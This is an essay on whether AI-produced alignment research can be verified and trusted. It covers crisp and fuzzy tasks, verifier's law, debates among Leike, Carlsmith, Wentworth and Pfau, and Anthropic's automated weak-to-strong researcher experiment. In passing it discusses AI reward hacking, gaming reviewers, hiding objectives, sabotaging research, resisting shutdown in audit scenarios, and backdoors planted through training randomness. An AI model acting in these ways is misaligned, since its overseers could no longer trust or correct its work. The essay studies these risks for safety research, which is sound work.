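# How verifiable AI-produced safety research must be before it can be trusted

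## What makes a safety research task objective?

AI safety research studies how to build and deploy artificial intelligence systems without causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as their developers and users intend. The field produces several kinds of work, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives recent examples of most of them. Some researchers develop training methods. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, showed that one form of training can reduce reward hacking, which means raising a score by means that do not serve its purpose. Others build evaluations or test existing ones, as Marks and colleagues did when they examined whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in a language model. Others try to explain model behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal circuits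 at work when a model reasons backwards to a false answer. Developers also write risk assessments, which combine results like these into a judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release.

AI systems already do part of this work. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues still wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote almost all of it by the end of the year. Claude also did most of the transcript reading, ran standard jobs such as fine-tuning with little help, and passed the alignment team's brainstorming interview.

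Marius Hobbhahn, in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes two ways of delegating safety research to AI. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a process that people have designed. In research automation, AI takes over the research process itself, including the choice of what to investigate. Anthropic's automated auditing is an example of pipeline automation. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test could prevent by harming someone, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate AI model then grades the transcript. Under research automation, an AI would also decide which behaviours to audit and how to measure them. Hobbhahn thought many safety pipelines could be automated immediately, but was much more sceptical that the models of the time could take over the research process.

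*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the division of work between people and AI agents might shift. Early on, people set the targets and weigh the evidence while agents optimise metrics and generate test environments. Later, the agents invent the metrics and propose the research directions, and the human researchers act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. An AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and analyses results with little human direction is an automated researcher, and its usefulness depends on whether anyone can tell its good results from its bad ones. Its research can be badly misleading even without deliberate sabotage, through honest error or through training that rewards work for looking right. Sabotage would require even stricter checks.

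### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following a 2024 post by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a mathematical result is crisp, and they also consider writing the code for an experiment crisp. A fuzzy task has no clear success criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Their two examples are identifying the objects in an image and deciding what a research paper implies.

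Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can look at one and answer correctly. People judging what a research paper implies may look just as carefully and all be wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues call a task where human judgement is systematically flawed in this way a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Having more reviewers tends to cancel out random mistakes but not shared ones, so even widespread approval of such work does not show that it is correct.

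This is also why a model's skill at fuzzy tasks in general is poor evidence of its skill at the hard ones. Writing is a fuzzy task that models already do well, but people can usually recognise good writing, so their feedback is a sound training signal. Leike reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though it spent a good part of 2025 researching how to supervise them. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels did not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add. In a post on X in April 2026, Leike wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste.

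In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) framed the supervision problem as answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true or whether anyone came to harm during an agent's long series of actions. The question has a correct answer, called the ground truth, but the people supervising the model usually cannot get at it. They rely instead on a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the property they care about, or on a judge, which is a person or AI model that decides whether a piece of work is good or correct.

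Some tasks can be graded without a judge. For example, anyone can run a piece of code and see what happens, which Leike calls outcome-based evaluation. A task is outcome-gradable when a program can score the result automatically, whatever method produced it. If no program can do this, researchers can pay better experts for better labels, but eventually they run out of better experts. Some questions also have a definite outcome that nobody should try to observe. Leike's example is whether an agent will cause harm, because it would be unacceptable to test this by letting the agent act and counting the injured.

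### Three meanings of "objective"

People who call a task objective may mean that a rule determines its answer, that experts agree on the answer, or that the answer is true. All three hold for a sum or a chess problem, so the distinction hardly matters there. In safety research, an answer can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

An objective scoring rule can give a result that doesn't measure what researchers want to know. For example, a program can count how often a model answers honestly on a fixed list of questions, and a second laboratory that runs the same program will get about the same figure. But researchers can't tell from that figure whether the model is honest in other situations.

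Experts can also agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. This was a reasonable belief, since the other waves they knew of did need a medium. The field gave the idea up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to argue that expert judgement can fail across a whole field, but they also note how physics recovered. Physicists could test the idea, fail, and try again without serious consequences. Safety researchers can't do this for the claims that matter most, because an error about whether a model is safe may come to light only after a developer has deployed it.

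A claim can be true or false even if no rule or consensus settles it yet. For example, what will happen in 2040 is a matter of fact, but someone who has to grade a forecast today can't use that fact.

A crisp task is defined by a rule and by agreement. Meeting that definition does not guarantee the truth about what ultimately matters, and much of the trouble with automated safety research comes from assuming that it does.

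### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a post from 2025, gives a more practical account. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and so easy to train an AI on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is (he labels this "objective truth");
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- a checker can handle many solutions at the same time;
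- the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- the check yields a graded score, so that one can rank solutions and not merely pass or fail them.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems of this type by proposing a candidate, measuring it and trying again. Of the five properties, benchmarks most often lack the fifth, a graded score, because an answer is usually just right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions produces one.

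From these properties Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the more easily people or programs can verify a task, the more easily developers can train an AI to do it. He reasons that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, any reliable check can serve as the reward, and a fast, precise check allows many training steps with a lot of information in each. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI had already solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it includes few cases that could have counted against him. As Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar worry about HCAST, a suite of tasks that researchers use to measure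 AI agents. The post argues that such suites contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overstate what agents can do on long projects.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems seem to make little real effort on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't help grade. This evidence is one researcher's impression, but it is roughly what verifier's law would predict.

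Two of Wei's properties need care when the task is safety research. Wei defines objective truth as agreement, but people can agree on something false, as physicists once did about the aether. Low noise is harder to achieve. A safety score can be quick to compute, easy to run ten thousand times and finely graded, and still be only loosely correlated with how the model will behave when it matters. Speed and scale then do harm as well as good, since they let a researcher optimise the wrong thing faster.

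Wei notes that preparation can make a task much easier to verify. Anybody can mark a competition maths problem with an answer key, and a programmer can check a solution without reading it by running a broad enough set of test cases. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it faster to mark answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

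Safety researchers have also invested in making progress measurable, and Leike lists several areas where they now have a metric. For training a strong model under a weak teacher, the metric is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best that a training method closes. For models in production, it is the result of automated auditing, which he calls very imperfect but also the best alignment metric available. For control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, it comes from automated attacks on the safeguards. In other areas, he suggests, researchers could write a scoring guide, optimise against it, and revise it until it becomes hard to game. In each case, people still have to make a fuzzy judgement about whether the metric measures the right thing, but they make it once, in advance, instead of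 every time a result comes in.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts whole fields by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" domains, people judge work mainly by whether it improves a clear quantitative metric, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Some safety research fits this description, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on tests.

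In normal science, the questions are looser, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits other data, and what it predicts. Scientists have nonetheless often reached consensus and made progress on such questions, which Carlsmith attributes to contact with experiments and the formal methods of mathematics and logic. He places a large share of alignment research in this category. A typical example is the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models they fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned. Such research has advantages over biology or neuroscience, since experimenters can inspect and alter every part of a model and run tests at computer speed.

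Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal proof can settle the matter in time, so people have to evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it. His central examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes identifying threats, trying to define agency, and developing overall strategies for safety. The classification depends on which checks are available, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it was not conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that others could test. A topic's classification can also change, as when more capable models allowed researchers to run experiments on questions about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual work and cites the persistent disagreement in these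 fields, though he allows that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the middle category, and the disagreement matters because most current safety research falls there. Carlsmith argues that rival interpretations of an experiment usually make further testable predictions. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the interpretation that matters concerns a more capable model in conditions nobody can safely reproduce. Both can be right, because an experiment may firmly establish what a given model did in a given setting while its bearing on other models remains a matter of opinion.

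Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, such as reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims, from process-focused evaluation, such as asking about its authors' reputation and the quality of the peer review. People often rely on the second when the work itself is hard to assess. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent is also assuming that the suspect could not invent so good a story, so the same alibi from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

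Scientists rely on process evidence more than they tend to notice. They generally assume that a colleague is trying to find the right answer and not merely one that will pass review. For an AI system, that assumption needs its own support. One way to get it, in Carlsmith's example, is to train a model on the easiest physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and extrapolate from the results to estimate its reliability on even harder ones that nobody can check.

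### Five tasks on the scale

The first example is an agent that has to raise a benchmark score. A program computes the score, preferably on held-out data, which the agent has not seen, and the agent succeeds if the score rises. The task is crisp and outcome-gradable, and it can have all five of Wei's properties. However, the score does not measure whether the benchmark was worth improving on.

The criteria for writing an experiment's code are nearly as clear. The code should run, pass a good set of tests and do what the experimental plan specifies. A commenter on Leike's post objected that such work is full of small judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to report as interesting. Most of these probably don't matter much, but some do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The code would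 pass every automated check, but the experiment would be worthless. An experienced reviewer who thought to look at file names would catch the problem, so a full check requires both the tests and a person who knows how experiments fail.

Building a deception test is a less objective task, because checking that the test works requires models whose honesty is already known. Researchers can make such models by training one to hide an objective, then seeing whether the test distinguishes it from an ordinary model. This gives a clear result for those models. But a model trained to deceive may not deceive in the same way as one that learned to do so on its own, and there is no ground truth for the second kind. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can be no better than those tests. A deception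 test must succeed on the artificial models, but experts may well disagree about how much more that success shows.

Judging whether an experiment on a small model bears on a deployed one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. In his talk, Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI in which he and his colleagues had a small model supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. On a range of language tasks, the large model did better than its teacher, even when it was four orders of magnitude larger. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which answers people prefer, it hardly improved on its teacher. Leike took this as some evidence that training on human feedback will stop working well once models outgrow their supervisors, but he added that people are not small models, so the argument was an analogy and not a proof. The experiment's accuracy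 figures are objective, but the strength of the analogy is a matter of judgment, and repeating the experiment would not change that. To settle it, researchers would have to run the comparison with human supervisors and a model that does exceed them, on questions whose answers they know from another source.

Estimating the risk of a future model is the least crisp task. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, a final estimate of how likely a model is to be safe, based on all the evidence. Carlsmith likewise regards this work as at least partly conceptual, even when all the evidence comes from experiments, because somebody has to combine the evidence. That step can go wrong even when each piece of evidence is sound. Suppose that ten papers each report reassuring results, and that each has a one-in-five chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the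 chance that all ten are mistaken is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If the only source of doubt is an assumption about how models behave that all ten share, the chance is one in five. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the overall estimate depends on a judgement about shared assumptions that no single paper contains.

Only a model's conduct after release, over a long period and with real stakes, would directly test an estimate of its risk of causing a disaster, and by then the developer has already acted on the estimate. Even a good record would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because the chance of a year without a disaster is 99 per cent if the annual risk is one per cent and still 80 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent.

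## Is safety research easier to check than to do?

Handing safety research to AI saves effort only if people can judge the results with less work and skill than it would take to produce them. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that they can. In his view, people need only what he called a minimal viable product rather than a full solution to the alignment problem. This product is an AI system that makes faster progress on alignment than they can and is aligned well enough for that one job. If the system produces most of the research, people can concentrate on evaluating that research.

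Such a system could be narrower than a general-purpose assistant. It would not need internet access, long-term goals or much knowledge of biology, and it could be expensive to run because it would not have to compete with commercial products. It would not have to point out every flaw it knew of in a proposal, as long as people could find the flaws another way. Leike's rule was to mistrust whatever the system produces and discard anything people cannot rigorously evaluate.

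The system also would not have to be better than the best human researchers. Carlsmith, who takes the idea from Leike, argues that building a trustworthy AI at the level of a top expert is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. So if humans could eventually work out how to build a safe superintelligence, they could also build the expert-level AI, which could then do the rest of the work much faster than people could. OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a team that aimed to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. Leike discussed the plan in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

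### The evidence that checking is easier

In many fields, people can recognise good work that they could not have produced. Football fans can tell which side is winning, and shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. A website like Instagram, in Wei's example, takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Most computer scientists also believe a mathematical version of this idea, that P does not equal NP. If they are right, then for a large class of problems a computer can check a solution quickly but has no quick way to find one.

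Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, once had separate committees review the same papers, they still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94 per cent of decisions to accept the most highly rated papers.

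The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also shows only that the reviewers share a standard, which could be a bad one. Leike allowed for this by claiming only that evaluating a paper for NeurIPS is easier than writing one that gets in. He left open whether such papers advance knowledge.

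He also listed exceptions to the principle. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers would need a laboratory to find out.

Leike also argued that if alignment research is not easy to evaluate, human research is in trouble too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked. Readers of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of his 2022 posts on the plan, raised two objections. One was that people are too easily convinced, often accepting informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy shows. The other was that training may select an AI's proposals for looking sound, whereas a human colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes but has not been selected in that way.

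### The objection from appearances

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, comes from their different views on how easy it is to check solutions. He writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if checking were generally easy, delegation would be viable almost everywhere. He doubts that checking is easy even for household goods. A buyer can check a chair's price and colour, but won't find out for years how it affects their back. On this view, delegating work reliably gets people the properties they can check, and with AI those don't include all the properties they need.

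The mathematical argument does not show that safety research is easier to check than to do, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Defenders of delegation reply that nobody has to check every possible program. If a program is too strange to assess, the checker can reject it and ask for another.

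Leike's rule of discarding whatever people cannot evaluate can mean losing good work. He imagines an AI that writes efficient code relying on its unexplained intuition that some number is prime. The intuition may be right, but people would have to discard the code and use something slower. He thought safety research could tolerate even a large loss of this kind. The rule also assumes that reviewers can tell when they are unable to evaluate something, which is least likely when an argument is persuasive and wrong.

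One critic of Leike's plan claimed that this will be the usual case. A search for proposals that look good to a reviewer will also turn up proposals that fool the reviewer, and there may be many more of those. In one illustration, a reviewer would find 2²⁰⁰ possible documents of a given length promising as alignment proposals, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A promising document chosen at random would then have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, or about one in 10³⁰. The reviewer cannot improve these odds by selecting for appearance again, because all of these documents already look promising.

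The obvious problem with this calculation is that it would also imply that almost every persuasive proposal by a human researcher is wrong. Researchers do not draw documents at random, and neither does an AI that reaches its answer by working on the problem. The critic replied that people can observe their own reasoning and so have grounds to trust the process behind a proposal, whereas an AI might find it easier to fake a chain of reasoning that people can follow than to use one. If so, the calculation does not show that delegation fails, but it does show how heavily reviewers must rely on evidence about the process when they can judge only how convincing a proposal looks.

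In the same discussion, Leike considered a strong claim, that people can tell good proposals from bad or at least never accept a bad one. He conceded that it was probably false, though it might hold for the first systems that can do useful alignment research. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also said that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, since an AI can always produce more.

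### A proof, a code change and a threat model

The two sides are easier to compare on particular pieces of work.

A formal proof suits Leike's case best. He describes an AI system that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the AI or even understand the proof. Wentworth's objection applies only to the choice of statement. Suppose the theorem is that a certain training method never produces a deceptive model. The proof checker can confirm the theorem for the researchers' definition of "deceptive", but they have only informal arguments that the definition covers the behaviour that worries them.

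A code change is harder to check. People can usually run the code to see whether it works, but Leike points out that this doesn't help if they suspect that running it is dangerous. They would then have to find any hidden flaw by reading the code, and he concedes that rewriting it from scratch might be easier. A reviewer may also not know what to look for. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this attack would approve the code.

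Formal verification, in which a programmer proves that code meets a written specification, would move code closer to the first case. Willison (2025) reports Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring these methods into mainstream use, partly because language models make the difficult tools easier to work with. But writing an exact specification can take as much work as writing the code, and a proof would not reveal the backdoor if the specification left out the source of randomness.

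A threat model is an account of how an AI system might come to cause serious harm. People can't run it or prove it, so they have to judge it by argument. If an AI describes a route to disaster that a threat model overlooks, people can often see that it is right, but if it says the threat model is complete, they can't confirm this without searching for gaps themselves. Leike acknowledges in his 2022 post that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

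So checking is clearly easier than doing for the proof, usually easier for the code change, and easier for the threat model only when the AI finds a fault. Unfortunately, a developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know that nothing important is missing.

### Checks as training signals

Developers also need good checks to make an AI good at research. Wei's verifier's law implies that they can train an AI most easily on work they can score reliably. Carlsmith adds that even when developers do not train on a check directly, they can use it to tell whether an AI did a task well, and keep adjusting its instructions, tools and training data until it does better.

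A flawed check does damage both when the AI is trained and when its work is later reviewed. Suppose reviewers catch nine out of ten kinds of mistake. Training on their judgments discourages the AI from making those nine but not the tenth, and even encourages the tenth if it makes the work look more impressive. The same reviewers later find very few mistakes and conclude that the AI has become reliable. Bowkis and colleagues give this as one reason to expect mistakes in automated alignment research to be harder to catch than those in human research, because optimisation concentrates an AI's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

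Rewarding an AI for work that reviewers like can teach it to fool them. Developers could avoid this by training it to imitate good researchers instead, because a model trained to predict what a careful researcher would write is not rewarded for fooling reviewers. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether this would work, and points out that alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples to learn from.

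Another option is to train AI systems on questions that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to questions they can't. In 2022 Leike wanted to rely on this as little as possible. He wrote that once people stop evaluating what their systems do, they can't tell whether the skill is still carrying over, perhaps until it is too late.

### Is capability research easier to automate?

These difficulties are more dangerous if they slow safety research more than capabilities research, because AI could then soon make models more capable while not yet helping much to make them safe. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin argues that this may happen because of a trade-off between direct and safe feedback.

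The most direct way to learn whether a drug works is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Griffin thinks direct feedback is usually safe enough for capability research, without claiming that automating the research is itself safe. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good one eventually improves benchmark results. Even the value of a document on company culture might eventually show up in profits. Safety researchers have no equivalent, because they can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. They have to use safer substitutes that may not be worth optimising, such as whether reviewers like the research.

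The usual reply is that other sciences have much the same problem. Nobody can train a medical AI on whether its ideas cure Alzheimer's disease, because finding out takes far too long, so developers would have to use short-term substitutes such as expert opinion. Capability results can mislead too, since researchers can pick a favorable benchmark or overfit to the test. On this view, people can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, or whether it will lead to further work, about as well as they can in other fields. Only the last step, inferring from the results whether a very capable system is safe, is unusually hard. Companies that want automated scientists will have to learn to train on imperfect substitutes anyway, and safety researchers could use the same methods.

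Carlsmith also finds this somewhat reassuring, but warns that the methods might come too late if capability research speeds up first. He thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate than safety research.

I would separate training from correction here.

The reply is convincing about training, since hardly any field can train an AI on final outcomes. But medical researchers eventually run a clinical trial and learn which of their substitutes for those outcomes misled them. The equivalent trial for safety research is the deployment that Griffin rules out.

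Gradual progress may allow a partial test of safety research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that AI development has been more incremental than some people feared, with many successive models, so researchers can learn from each one and need not get alignment right the first time. This helps with failures that appear in today's models and do tolerable harm, but much less with failures that appear only once a model is capable enough to do serious damage.

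### A forecast of which research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate whether AI will speed up safety research or capability research first. It predicts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold, making ten years of progress in one, before safety research does. The author rated five areas of each kind of research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings meaning that AI could speed up the work more easily. The weighted average was 5.21 for safety research and 6.45 for capability research. The table shows the average rating on each factor, calculated from the author's figures.

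| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Company incentives | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The scores for safety and capabilities research overlap. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, higher than improvements to pre-training algorithms (5.37), which depend heavily on computing power. Building the software that lets models act as agents scored highest, at 7.35.

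Almost all of the gap between the two averages comes from the feedback factor. Without it, safety research would score 5.94 and capability research 6.02. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the author's judgement that safety results are harder to check, and it isn't independent evidence for that judgement.

The forecast took about a week to make, and its author asks readers to take it lightly. The results are sensitive to the weights, and the ratings are uncertain because they blend the author's opinions with those of three AI models. The method also leaves out how easily work can run in parallel, where human bottlenecks arise, and whether researchers would move between fields. Advances in AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less. The difference of 1.24 points also can't be converted into a number of months between the two speed-ups.

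One commenter disagreed about the length of tasks. Capability researchers need to measure what their models can do, and once a model can do most week-long tasks, a straightforward test takes weeks. They would then have to speed up the test or find a quicker substitute. Much alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. If the commenter is right, capability research will lose some of its advantage in feedback as models improve.

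### Automating the empirical work first

Carlsmith proposes starting with the safety research that people can already evaluate. AI would first take over empirical alignment research, the part that resembles normal science. People would then use this large supply of research to get better at evaluating conceptual work, and automate that too. The automated researchers could run many experiments on ways to help people judge difficult arguments. They could also study how models behave when they move from questions people can check to questions people can't, and examine the models' internals for signs of whether to trust them.

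The plan would be circular if its first step required AI to do a lot of conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it does not. Some conceptual work would remain, such as combining the results into an argument that the automated researcher is safe to use, but he thinks humans can probably do most of it.

A reader of his essay questioned the second step. If researchers train an AI to evaluate alignment work and it does well on easy and moderately hard cases, it may have learned to recognise good research, or only research that looks good to people. Its results would be the same either way wherever human judgement is sound, and would differ only on the hardest cases, where nobody could see the difference. Experiments can reduce this doubt by including questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers researchers know from another source, though such questions are scarce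 in philosophy and long-range forecasting.

Another reader objected to the first step, arguing that normal science already depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had found sources that put the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, at about one millisecond, and others that put it at ten. The lower figure seemed to come from measuring how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells and assuming that reabsorption removed it, but the reader believed that it mostly diffused away. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers. To resolve the conflict, someone has to suspect that one experiment does not measure what it is thought to measure. The reader expected some empirical alignment research to contain similar mistakes.

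Carlsmith answered that experiments can still check research of this kind. Proposing that the chemical diffuses away may take conceptual insight, but once an AI has proposed it, people can test it. The reader replied that this covers only the insights the AI supplies, and that people would still not know what it had failed to mention. The reader had found that language models often praise an analysis without pointing out its central confusion.

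Carlsmith then said that the same problem arises when developers ask an AI for a better model architecture, so it gives no reason to think that alignment research is especially hard to automate. This is a fair answer about which field AI will automate first, but it is less reassuring about whether to trust the results. Developers who miss a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous model, whereas missing a better architecture is only a lost opportunity.

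### The exchange between Pfau and Leike

Leike returned to the plan in *Alignment is not solved* in 2026, by which time AI was doing much of his team's routine work. He acknowledged that research taste, the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing, might remain hard to automate. He suggested that developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let models try many ideas, including poor ones, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting results many times. He added that decisions that depend on taste took up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would let people get far more done.

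Jacob Pfau, who later wrote the AI Security Institute paper with Bowkis and colleagues, replied in the comments that the greater danger was having one model, or a few closely related ones, do most of the research. The models would tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody independent would catch them. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, which works even if individual scientists don't have excellent judgement.

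Pfau also denied that people could set the fuzzy part of research aside and check it separately. He argued that every long crisp task involves small judgement calls throughout, and that it is impractical for people to check them all. He expected the problem to get worse as models move beyond what humans can do, because there will be fewer good human examples to learn from and developers will rely more on people's preferences, which are less reliable.

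Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expected a period in which AI does more and more of the research while humans still evaluate the important results. He thought people could use what they learned from those evaluations to change the models' instructions and avoid the shared errors. On the second point, he said that most of the small decisions arguably don't matter much, but granted that improving performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan. On the third, he replied that a human-level researcher does not need to go far beyond human ability, so developers can collect suitable training data from alignment researchers.

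Leike's first answer works well for errors that people discover. If every copy of a model makes the same mistake, one change to its instructions may correct all of them, which is much easier than correcting a whole profession. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a reviewer who reads only the important results will not see a bad decision several steps earlier in the code. Replicating the result many times with the same model would not reveal it either if each copy makes the same decision. Leike is probably right that most such decisions are harmless, but neither he nor Pfau offered a way to tell in advance which ones are harmful.

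Pfau also worried that models' judgement could become too good for people to follow. Experienced scientists often sense which research directions will prove fruitful but struggle to explain why. An AI that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop a similar sense from far more research than any person has seen. People would then have to either let it choose directions for reasons they cannot assess, or insist on reasons they can follow and lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

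## What have automated researchers achieved where success is a number?

In two 2026 experiments from Anthropic's Fellows programme, automated researchers worked on problems where a score determines success. In April, a team reported that AI agents had found ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. In August, a team with two of the same authors reported that agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. The agents worked by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score. They beat the human results both times, but the people worked under tighter limits, and some of the agents' methods failed outside the setting where they were found.

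### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a strong model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, as in the OpenAI experiment that Leike described. A good method gets the strong model to perform almost as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

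The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The team wanted a large gap in ability, but also a teacher that did better than chance. Both models had to be small so that a training run would take less than two hours and the agents could try many ideas.

The models had three yes-or-no tasks. In the chat task, the model decides which of two replies is better, and in the maths and coding tasks, it decides whether a solution is correct. The chat task resembles the one on which OpenAI's strong model had hardly improved on its teacher. For each task, the team held back some test examples from the same source as the training data and others from a different or harder source. In the coding task, for instance, the two models trained on solutions to easy and medium problems,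 and some test examples came from harder problems.

The score was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the test examples right and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a gap of 20 points. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent has recovered 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 4.6/20, or 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

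The accuracies in this example are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the best human and agent results from the experiment. PGR does not show how large the gap was. If the ceiling had been 62 per cent, a PGR of 0.97 would mean an improvement of less than two points.

### What the agents found in five days

Two of the authors set the human baseline. They took four methods from earlier papers and spent seven days tuning them on the chat data. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best PGR they reached was 0.23.

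Each agent then got an isolated workspace and the code for the human-tuned methods. The agents shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets, and let the agents decide how to organise their work.

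The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

Without starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news page about the experiment, reports that even this result was almost three times the human baseline. More detailed instructions, however, made the results worse. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full training runs, while agents without one tended to test an idea with little compute first.

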